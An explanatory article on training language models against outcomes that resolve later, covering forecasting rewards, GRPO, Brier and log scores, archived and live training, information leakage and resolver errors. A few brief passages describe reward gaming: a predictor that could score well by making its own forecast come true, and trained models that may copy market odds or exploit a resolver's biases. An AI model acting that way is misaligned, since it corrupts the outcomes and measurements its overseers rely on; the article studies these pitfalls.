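# Delayed real-world outcomes as a training signal for language models

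## What does it mean to train a language model on outcomes that arrive later?

Training a language model (a program that continues text) on delayed outcomes means scoring its answers against what later happens, then adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can usually score an answer within minutes, because a person or another program can judge it as it stands. With delayed outcomes, the score depends on a fact that nobody knows when the model answers, such as whether two countries will sign a ceasefire or whether a customer will still be buying three months later. A score computed from such a fact is called an outcome reward. The moment the fact becomes known is the resolution, and the wait between the answer and the resolution is the latency.

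Training on later outcomes is attractive because no one has to annotate the data. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model this way in *Future-as-Label*, and they point out that the passage of time provides the label for each forecast. How much a model can learn from these labels depends on how it is trained.

### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. Its policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action available in a situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat starts by switching at random, and over many attempts it settles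 on heating the room when it is cold, because doing so earned points.

A language model fits the same description. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine a probability for every possible token. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and training depends on that variety. One complete attempt, including any reasoning and tool use before the final answer, is called a rollout. In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), a rollout contains web searches and page reading as well as the final forecast.

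Policy-gradient learning turns scored rollouts into changes to the weights. For any rollout, calculus gives the direction in which to nudge the weights so that this rollout becomes more likely. The trainer multiplies that direction by a number for how well the rollout did:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(rollout | prompt)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the rollout, and A is the advantage, which is positive if the rollout did better than expected and negative if it did worse. Training makes rollouts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Simpler versions of the method apply the same A to every token in the rollout, whether or not that token contributed to the outcome.

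Judging whether an answer did better than expected requires a baseline. If every answer to an easy question earns a point, making all of them more likely teaches the model nothing, so trainers subtract the reward they expected on that question. The older standard method trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate this expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that method with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same question several times (64 in that work) and the group's average reward serves as the baseline.

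Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), describes a hard problem on which 31 attempts fail and one succeeds, so the average reward is 1/32. Standard GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the right answer an advantage of about 5.6 and each wrong one −0.18. Training then makes the reasoning in the successful attempt much more likely. The method needs the attempts to differ. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes that when they are too alike, the advantages vanish and learning stalls. If eight rollouts all forecast 12%, for example, they receive the same reward whatever the outcome, and the model learns nothing from them.

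### Where the reward comes from

The best-known source of rewards for training language models is human opinion. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected people's rankings of model outputs and trained models on them. Evaluators preferred the answers of a resulting model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Usually, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions are used as rewards. These rewards measure how an answer strikes a reader at the time, so a business plan that reads well scores well even if it later loses money.

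Mathematics and code allow a stricter test. For mathematics, the grader in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) extracts the final answer and uses a rule to compare it with the known solution. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that code is graded by whether it passes its tests. These checks take moments and require no subjective judgment, but they only work where somebody already has the answer or a way to test for it.

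Levy places forecasting in a grey zone next to these checkable subjects, because no true answer exists when the model responds, but one will later. Unlike in arithmetic, the right answer to a single question may not earn the most reward. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the right forecast is one in six however the die lands. Yet if a six comes up, the rollout that answered "100%" earns the most. The right forecast earns the most only when rewards are added up over many rolls.

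Levy measured how much random outcomes harm training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one condition, the model earned reward for the correct number. In another, the correct answer set the percentage chance of heads in a weighted coin flip, and training used only the result of the flip. One of the two coin-flip runs performed close to training on the true answers, and the other performed close to training with no useful signal. Two runs on a small model are weak evidence, but they suggest that luck in the outcomes can determine whether training works.

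### Scoring a probability

A forecaster has to output a probability, so the reward needs a formula that compares that probability with a yes-or-no outcome. The two common formulas are the Brier score and the log score. In both, p is the forecast and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

The Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Training maximizes reward, so the reward is the negative of the Brier score.

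The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher is better. The same 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that reporting one's true belief gives the best score on average. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the event really has probability q, the expected score of a forecast p is

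(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. If q is 70%, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.21, while shading it to 90% or 50% raises that to 0.25. If the penalty were instead the distance between p and y, which looks just as reasonable, the honest forecast would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% would have 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. Rewarding a model only for picking the right side has a similar defect, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will produce overconfidence. The algebra also assumes that issuing the forecast doesn't change q, which is false for some forecasts that people act on.

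Proper scores encourage calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 70% of the events that a calibrated model puts at 70% should happen. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that calibration is a property of many forecasts together. No single outcome can show that a 70% forecast was wrong. Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. If 27% of the events in a collection happen, a model that answers "27%" to every question is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Xu and colleagues warn that outcome rewards may under some conditions push models towards this sort of answer.

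As a wrong forecast approaches certainty, the log score's penalty grows much faster than the Brier score's. If an event doesn't happen, a 99% forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, twice that of a 70% forecast. Its log penalty is almost four times that of a 70% forecast, and the log penalty for a 100% forecast is infinite. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, therefore limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% when they trained one version of a model on each score. Over three repetitions, the two versions' average Brier scores were within about 0.001 of each other, and the log-trained version was somewhat better calibrated.

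### One question, from forecast to update

One question in that comparison was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The prediction date was 3 December 2025. The model received the question, the conditions for a yes (a written agreement signed by authorised representatives of both governments; informal understandings didn't count) and summaries of recent news articles, the latest dated 2 December. American officials described a deal as nearly done in some of them, while Russia ruled out concessions in others.

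The model produces eight rollouts, each a stretch of reasoning that ends in a probability. In calendar time, nothing can score them until the two sides sign or the question closes, 88 days after the prediction date. The resolver, a separate program with no access to the forecasts, then reads news from after the prediction date and records a 1 or a 0.

The arithmetic below uses four invented forecasts. The reward is the negative Brier score, and the advantage is the reward minus the group's average reward.

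| Forecast | Reward, no ceasefire | Advantage | Reward, ceasefire | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | +0.115 | −0.81 | −0.285 |
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.085 | −0.64 | −0.115 |
| 30% | −0.09 | +0.035 | −0.49 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.36 | −0.235 | −0.16 | +0.365 |

If the two sides sign nothing, the update makes the reasoning behind the 60% forecast less likely and raises the probability of the 10% rollout most. If they sign, it raises the probability of the 60% rollout most. The 30% rollout becomes slightly more likely in both cases because its forecast equals the group's average. Turtel and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it would rescale each reward by how much the rollouts happened to differ, which would distort the scoring rule's incentive.

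A model can easily read the news carefully and still make a forecast that scores badly, and the update then discourages the careful reading along with the forecast. The method works despite this because it trains on many questions; the training set held 7,076. *AlphaBet* (2026) gets more training signal from each question by having the model forecast it on successive dates and adding up the scores.

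### Archived and live training

The trainers already had the outcomes and hid them from the model, so nobody had to wait those 88 days. This is called archived training. It is fast, and trainers can repeat it as often as they like. Its weakness is leakage, where information from after the prediction date reaches the model through its inputs, its earlier training or the choice of questions.

In live training, the model commits to an output before anyone knows the outcome. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this on a daily cycle. At 20:00 the model researches a batch of questions about the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F, and the system stores the unscored rollouts. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, attaches rewards to the stored rollouts and updates the model. It drops any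 question whose outcome it cannot establish. The answers can't leak because they don't exist when the model makes its predictions, but the reward for a question about next quarter can't be computed until next quarter.

### Predictor, adviser and actor

Forecasting is the easiest case, because the model only has to describe the future. For a produce wholesaler that supplies a restaurant, the outcome could be whether the restaurant is still ordering after 90 days.

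A predictor outputs the probability that the restaurant stays. Its reward is a Brier or log score, which measures accuracy, so it earns as much for foreseeing a departure as for foreseeing a renewal. An adviser recommends a step to the sales manager, such as a discount, and is rewarded if the restaurant stays. That reward also depends on the manager, who may ignore the recommendation or carry it out badly. An actor takes the steps itself, and its reward depends on everything it did over the 90 days. For both the adviser and the actor, the reward also depends on what the restaurant would have done anyway, so a renewal doesn't prove that the model helped.

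*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates the actor's job. A model runs a wholesaler's buying desk for 90 days. Each morning it queries the sales records, orders stock and decides whether to buy emergency supplies for customers whose orders it couldn't otherwise fill. The simulator grades it once, after the last day, on the change in the value of the business. Customers who received short deliveries order less weeks later, and the records omit sales lost when stock runs out, so the model's choices shape the evidence it sees afterwards.

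A single outcome can score every possible forecast of an event, but only the action that was actually taken. Once the restaurant has left, anyone can calculate the score a forecast of 10% or 90% would have earned. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a message routed to one department, where the outcome shows whether that department was right but not which other one would have been. An archive can therefore be used to score eight forecasts of the same event, but not eight different discounts for the same restaurant. To compare actions within a group, GRPO needs either a simulator that can restart from the same morning, as the one by Bansal and colleagues can, or many similar customers.

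Training on delayed outcomes raises four difficulties. The first is latency, because the model that produced an output may be several versions out of date by the time the score arrives. The second is sparsity, because there are few scores for many decisions. The simulated buyer, for example, may make up to 60 tool calls on each of 90 mornings and receives one profit figure at the end. The third is confounding, because something else often drives both the model's output and the outcome. If managers offer discounts mainly to customers who are already leaving, discounts look harmful. The fourth is that a model can influence the outcome that determines its reward. An actor is meant to do this, but it also gives a predictor a way to score well by making its forecast come true.

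## How can events that have already happened be used as training labels?

Every language model's training text ends at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. A model whose text ends in mid-2024 has no record of early 2025, but its trainers can look up what happened then. In archived training, they ask the model a question as if it were still January 2025, withhold everything published later, and score its forecast against what happened in February.

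### From a news archive to an update

*Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, applies a simple form of the procedure to an archive of English-language news articles and their publication times. The trainers choose a prediction date and keep only articles published by then, excluding any with a missing or ambiguous timestamp. An automated pipeline then uses these articles to write a yes-or-no question about something that should become known days or weeks later.

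The trainers use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to resolve the questions, and they discard those it cannot resolve with high confidence. All this happens before training starts, so the outcomes are already recorded when the forecasting begins.

The model being trained is Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. For each question, it receives articles from before the prediction date and produces four rollouts, each ending in a probability. Each rollout's reward is the log score of its forecast, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the model. Each update covers 32 questions, so 160 updates make one pass through the 5,120 training questions.

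Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on questions with later prediction dates than any in training. On 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting website, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. On 500 questions from the automated pipeline, it fell from 0.243 to 0.198. Calibration error fell by more than half on both sets. A model from the same family with seven times as many weights, but without this training, scored 0.211 on the first set and 0.226 on the second.

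These gains start from a low base, since the untrained model barely beat a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25. A forecaster who knows only b, the share of questions that resolve yes, can forecast b every time and score b(1 − b). Turtel and colleagues do not report b for their test sets. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is about 30% on Metaculus as a whole, where a constant 30% forecast would score 0.21. If the test questions were typical, a model could have made roughly half of the improvement on Metaculus just by learning to give lower probabilities. Under the same assumption, the trained model would beat the constant 30% forecast by only 0.012 on the pipeline's own questions. Turtel and colleagues also have a stake in the result, since they work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company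 whose software generated the questions.

### What the other archived studies add

Lightning Rod's earlier experiment used questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet real money on events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 of these questions and added 100,000 written by the company's software. They trained a model with 14 billion weights and combined seven of its forecasts for each test question. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, it scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market price at the same moment, a harder benchmark than a base rate, scored 0.151. Training improved the model's score by 0.025 but left it 0.039 behind the market.

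Yes-or-no questions make a noisy training signal, because careless reasoning still gets the right answer about half the time. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main obstacles to training forecasters. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, OpenForecaster, on questions whose answer is a name or a place, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. OpenForecaster gives an answer and a probability that it is right, and a second model checks whether the answer matches the true one.

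Their pipeline discarded most of the questions it generated. One model drafted about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the question. After further filtering, 52,183 remained. On 302 held-out questions, OpenForecaster, which has 8 billion weights, outscored gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights that had not received this training. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final training set also included 2,000 of those. Chandak and colleagues work at academic institutes and have released their data and model.

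Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published in March 2026, describes a system in which research agents collect evidence on each question before training begins and put it in a fixed dossier in the prompt. The model then describes several scenarios for when the event might happen, and the system combines them into a probability. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b this way on about 10,000 questions and raised its score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. On this scale, perfect foresight earns 100, a constant forecast of 50% earns 0, and a constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of yes outcomes in the previous tournament, earns 22.3. Without the dossiers and the scenario tools, training added only about 3 points. Mantic is a forecasting company, and the post appeared on the website of Thinking Machines, which sells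 the training service that Mantic used.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi and colleagues trained a model to research a question as well as forecast its outcome. The model makes up to three web searches per question, reads pages and looks up financial data, and the Brier score of its final forecast determines the reward for the whole sequence. They trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions and withheld the market price, because the forecasts of every model that could see the price drifted towards it. Training cut the average number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25 and raised the share of questions the model answered from 79% to nearly all.

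The trained model scored better than every frontier model in the comparison, but its 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, where lower is better, is effectively a tie on 265 questions. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten all of them. The questions were hard by design, since the authors kept only those with market probabilities between 10% and 90%, but the market itself scored 0.189. The experiment shows that outcome rewards can change how a model searches, but not that the searching produced useful forecasts.

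Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for customers of its training service, does report the trivial forecasts. In Brier scores converted from its results (lower is better), the example model improves from 0.200 to 0.171 on 256 later questions, compared with 0.229 for a constant forecast at the training set's base rate. The table compares these results with the two constant forecasts. If a study does not give the base rate, the best possible constant forecast can still score no worse than 0.25.

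| Study and test questions | Trained model | Always 50% | Always the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus | 0.179 | 0.25 | 0.21 if 30% resolved yes |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 experiment, Polymarket | 0.190 | 0.25 | 0.25 or better |
| Afifi and colleagues, Polymarket | 0.254 | 0.25 | 0.25 or better |
| Thinking Machines, prediction markets | 0.171 | 0.25 | 0.229 |
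| Mantic, Metaculus (higher is better) | 45.8 | 0 | 22.3 |

The results in these rows can't be ranked against each other because the questions differ in difficulty. Mantic and Thinking Machines offer the clearest evidence that training taught the model more than a base rate, but both have a commercial interest in that result.

### Choosing the reward

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate, but the training algorithm can undo this incentive. In the 2025 Polymarket experiment, standard GRPO produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning put the chance at "almost zero", but its final forecast was 0.000.

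The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and two rollouts forecast 1% and 10%. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the 1% forecast scores better by about 0.01. One time in ten it happens, and the 1% forecast scores worse by 0.17. The 10% forecast scores better on average because that rare loss is so large. Dividing by the standard deviation turns each difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The 1% forecast then gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 once, so training favours it.

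When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. They reduced this new problem by adding penalties for gibberish and a bonus for a good explanation, so the reward no longer came from outcomes alone.

The choice between the Brier and log scores seems to matter less. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score and suggested that its limited range was the reason. This is plausible because one surprise can dominate an update under the log score. If an event happens after two rollouts gave it 1% and 5%, their log scores differ by 1.61, even though both forecasts were poor. That is about four times the difference between forecasts of 40% and 60%. Under the Brier score, the first pair differs by 0.08 and the second by 0.20, so the surprise counts for less. However,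 the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%, which matters for rare disasters.

However, Mantic gives no figures for the instability. *Future-as-Label* trained successfully on the log score with forecasts limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the log score also seems to work with limits like these.

Open-ended questions need a further change to the reward. Chandak and colleagues first used a version of the Brier score in which a wrong answer given probability q loses q², a right one earns 2q − q², and an answer given zero probability earns nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated as 5%, then has an expected reward of 0.0025, so the model has almost no reason to make one. After training on this reward, the model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. They then added one point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward of the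 same guess to 0.0525, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence.

### Keeping later information out

Leakage makes a test score look better than it should. In training, it makes the reward favour whatever habit finds the leaked answer. Chandak and colleagues found the answer word for word in over 40% of the questions their pipeline had selected, and a model trained on unfiltered questions became a worse forecaster than it was before training.

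A model may have learned the outcome of a past event during earlier training. The obvious precaution is to use only events from after its knowledge cutoff, but developers publish cutoffs as guidance for users, not as guarantees. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When a prompt told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that the two governments announced only in November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed such a visit. The paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is a firm limit as long as nobody changes the weights afterwards.

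In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues state that every training event resolved after Qwen3's cutoff, but this is hard to verify. Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official cutoff and gives inconsistent dates when asked. It was released in April 2025, after the last training prediction date, and some of the test questions may also have resolved before its release. Any outcomes Qwen3 had memorized would be available to both the trained and untrained models, so memorization alone can't explain the difference between them, but the reward could have taught the trained model to rely on it more.

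Trainers can also test for memory directly. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which examines models that read central-bank statements, gives a model only a date and asks about an outcome it could know only from later text. A correct answer suggests memory, since the prompt contains no evidence to reason from. A second test compares versions of one model with different known training cutoffs to see whether each does better on the period its training text covers.

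The most common check for leakage is whether a model scores lower on questions that resolved after its training cutoff than on those that resolved before it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. Models legitimately know more about the months just after their cutoff than about later ones, so a drop in scores alone can't show that a model memorised answers.

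Their analysis also shows that even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly distort a model's score. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would give 30% to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.49. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score improves to 0.12, which is three-quarters of the improvement from knowing the answer. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth gives w(2 − w) of the full improvement.

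Zhang and Stadie measure leakage by looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff. Error should rise only gradually as a model's legitimate knowledge goes out of date, so a sudden jump suggests that the model had memorized earlier outcomes. Their other method compares the model with one that could not have seen any of the answers and whose knowledge fades at a similar rate. Both methods detected leaks that Zhang and Stadie had planted in test models. When they applied the methods to five commercial models that had looked suspect under the simple comparison, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested.

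A model that searches the web during training can find the answer there. Search engines can restrict results to a date range, but pages may have been edited later or carry the wrong date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that Google's filter let through pages with major later information for 71% of 393 questions, and a page that directly gave the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo did worse. Forecasts based on strongly leaking pages scored 0.10, against 0.24 for those based on clean pages (lower is better). That difference of 0.14 is larger than any training effect in the table above.

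Some of these pages had changed since their listed date, or the date was wrong. Others had a sidebar linking to newer stories. If a page would have mentioned an event had it happened, the lack of any mention can also be a clue. Paleka and colleagues add that the search engine's ranking reflects later knowledge. When they searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic.

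The best protection against leaking the outcome to the model is a copy of the web saved before the outcome was known. Chandak and colleagues search monthly snapshots of news sites and use nothing from the last month before a question resolves. Levy gives the model a tool that retrieves old revisions of Wikipedia pages, which exclude later edits. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has published 1,417 questions with web pages it saved before the questions resolved.

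Afifi and colleagues search the live web and filter the results. Their system blocks prediction-market sites, removes pages and lines dated too late, and has another model judge what remains. The filters also remove legitimate evidence. In one published rollout, the model had to predict whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, and no meeting took place. The filters rejected two background pages, and the model's estimate fell to 8% based on old articles. The model then found a report from April that negotiations were under way and raised its estimate to 75%, before settling on 20% because the talks were going through intermediaries.

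Leakage can occur even when every document has the right date, if a question was included because an event settled it early. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the outcome is already known in 2025, it must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another. The remedy is to keep a question only if either answer could have been confirmed by the time the dataset was made.

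Questions written from later news articles have a related bias, because newspapers mostly report what happened. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask without having read the story. Simple classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions in that dataset by exploiting such patterns. An answer may also have been public before the source article appeared, since an article published in June may describe something that other outlets reported in April. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web access look for the earliest date on which each answer was public, but they judged this too expensive for the training questions.

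*Future-as-Label* avoids the worst of this by writing questions only from articles published before the prediction date. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch go further by having their system write questions before anyone knows the answers. It wrote 1,499 in the autumn of 2025 and settled them in January 2026. Trainers have to wait only once and can then reuse the questions until new models have cutoffs later than the outcomes, which eventually happens with every archive. To get more questions, Lee and colleagues propose also training on older events that the model remembers poorly.

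One training question can reveal the answer to another. For example, learning who won an election also shows who won the primaries. The 2025 Polymarket experiment trained its model on each question only once, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting, and took the questions in date order. Paleka and colleagues point out that this order mainly teaches short-range forecasting, since the model has always just been trained on the previous week's events. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order.

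The split between training and test questions matters more. Thinking Machines drops every event that was still open on the date separating the two sets. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025. Some training outcomes therefore came after the test questions, and autumn rewards may have taught the model facts that helped it answer spring questions. This could account for some of the 7-point gain.

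Forecasts on questions that are still open avoid all these problems. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that large live tests had not reliably reproduced the human-level performance claimed on archived questions. It also concludes that professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems as of May 2026. The gap may be small. Mantic reports that its system, using models not trained for forecasting, beat most of the professionals in a live tournament in the fall of 2025.

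### When the settling model is wrong

In the study by Bosse and colleagues, an expert took 13 minutes per question to check an outcome by hand. At that rate, checking the training set of *Future-as-Label* would take over 1,100 hours, so trainers use a model instead. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 when the three disagreed. The expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. Two of the errors were wrong answers. In the other two, the system answered a question it should have cancelled because the agreed source never published the data.

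Even a low error rate distorts forecasts of rare events. If a resolver wrongly flips 2% of outcomes at random, events with a true probability of 1% will seem to happen about 3% of the time, and both scoring rules will train the model to answer 3%. The log score makes this worse in practice because it heavily penalizes a confident, correct forecast whenever the resolver makes a mistake.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with than random ones. The Gemini agents tended to accept search-result snippets at face value, and would not have cancelled any questions on their own. *Future-as-Label* keeps the resolver from seeing the forecasts, so they can't influence its rulings, but the model can still learn the resolver's biases. For example, if a resolver tends to record "no" when it finds little coverage, training will lower the forecasts for obscure events regardless of how often they happen.

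### Actions that no archive records

Training on archived outcomes assumes that the outcome would have been the same whatever the model said. That is safe for a forecast made in 2026 about an event in 2025, but it can fail when the model has to act on its forecast. The 2025 Polymarket experiment included a trading simulation in which the model bet one share on each of the 1,265 test questions, at the last quoted price plus one cent for costs. The model spent $433 and made a profit of $52. The prices came from a market in which it never traded. A single share would hardly have moved them, but an order for 50,000 might have, and the archive does not show what the price would then have been.

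The same limit applies to advice. The resolver could settle whether Russia and Ukraine signed a ceasefire by 1 March 2026 by reading the news. A diplomat would rather know whether they would have signed if the United States had threatened new sanctions in December. A model can estimate that probability too, but if nobody made the threat, no later article reports the result, so the answer can't be scored.

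## How does training work when each answer takes days or months to arrive?

In live training, the trainers have to store the model's rollouts until the outcomes are known. FutureWorld, which Han and colleagues released in April 2026, does this on the daily cycle described earlier. It stores one evening's rollouts and uses them to update the model the next evening.

### A loop that closes every day

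FutureWorld draws on 72 websites to produce about 2,000 usable questions a day and keeps 500 of them, balanced across subjects. The model makes four attempts at each question and has to search the web at least once per attempt. The reward is the negative Brier score, or −1 if the model fails to give a valid probability. The update trains the model only on text it wrote, including its search queries, and not on the search results.

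Han and colleagues ran the loop for eight days on three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They then gave the original models and every daily version the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy generally rose from version to version, while Brier scores and calibration errors fell. The trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not been trained on, and in some cases outscored GPT-5.4 with web search.

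Some of this gain may not come from better forecasting. A model can raise its reward just by no longer giving invalid answers. The models could also read prediction-market sites during their searches, so they may have learned to find the odds and copy them.

Over five days of observation, 35.65% of the questions had no answer at the scheduled time, because the source had not yet published it or the event had been postponed or cancelled. FutureWorld discards these questions, even if the answer appears a day later. At that rate, eight days of training would yield about 2,600 scored questions.

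A one-day horizon avoids most difficulties of delay. The model goes through at most one daily update between making a forecast and learning from it, and the world barely changes overnight. Questions that settle by the next evening, such as tomorrow's temperature or the price of hogs, may also require different skills from questions about the next quarter. Han and colleagues list longer delays as an open problem.

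### Many questions at once, few rounds a year

A model can learn from as many outcomes a day with a long delay as with a short one, once the first outcomes arrive. If FutureWorld had 500 new questions a day, each with a 90-day deadline, then after the first 90 days about 45,000 questions would be pending and about 500 outcomes would arrive every day, as with a one-day deadline. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) describes a forecaster that has many forecasts pending at once. Each outcome updates the newest version of the system, even though an older version made the forecast.

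The delay limits how often one round of learning can build on another. With a 90-day delay, the model first learns from an outcome on day 90. The first forecasts that benefit from this resolve on day 180, and until then every outcome is for a forecast made by the original model. This allows about four successive rounds a year, compared with 365 for a one-day delay.

The delay matters less for a predictor than for an adviser or an actor. A predictor can learn from 45,000 resolved questions much as it would from an archive, but an actor that offers a restaurant a discount needs the result before it can sensibly choose what to try next.

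Mathematicians study this kind of choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always picking the single best option.

Training may still work with only a few rounds of feedback. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) proves that a learner can come close to the best possible worst-case regret with a number of rounds proportional to log log T, where T is the number of decisions. For a million decisions, log log T is less than 3. But the proof assumes a fixed list of options whose average rewards never change, whereas a language model chooses among a practically unlimited number of texts.

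The effect of delay depends on whether the rewards are stable. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that if each option's average reward stays the same, delay increases regret by an amount that depends on how many outcomes are outstanding at once and does not grow with the number of decisions. Roughly, the added regret comes from the choices the learner makes blindly before the first results arrive.

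If the payoffs can change arbitrarily, delay keeps costing more as time goes on. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best achievable regret in this case as of the order of

√(TK) + √D

where K is the number of options and D is the sum of all the delays, counted in decisions. Suppose a company makes one decision a day for 1,000 days, choosing among ten options, and each result takes 90 days. Ignoring constant factors, the first term is 100 and the second is 300, so most of the regret comes from the delay.

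### The answers that arrive first

Early outcomes are often not typical of the rest. Suppose a training set has 1,000 questions about whether something will happen within 90 days, and 30% of them resolve yes, spread evenly over the period. An event can happen on any day, but nobody can record a no until the deadline. By day 30, about 100 questions have resolved, all of them yes.

| What the trainer counts | Yes | No | Apparent rate |
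|---|---|---|---|
| Only resolved questions, day 30 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Pending questions as no, day 30 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| All questions, day 90 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A model trained on the resolved questions would learn to answer 100%. A proper scoring rule would not prevent this, because 100% is the best forecast for those questions. The early-resolved questions that Paleka and colleagues found in archived datasets have the same bias.

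The problem can disappear and then return. If the trainer asks 1,000 such questions every day, then after 90 days about 300 yeses arrive each day from questions of all ages, and 700 noes arrive from the questions that have just reached their deadline, which is the right mix. If the trainer then doubles the number of new questions, the extra yeses start to arrive immediately, but the extra noes take 90 days. Thirty days after the change, 36% of the day's outcomes are yes, although the events are no more likely than before.

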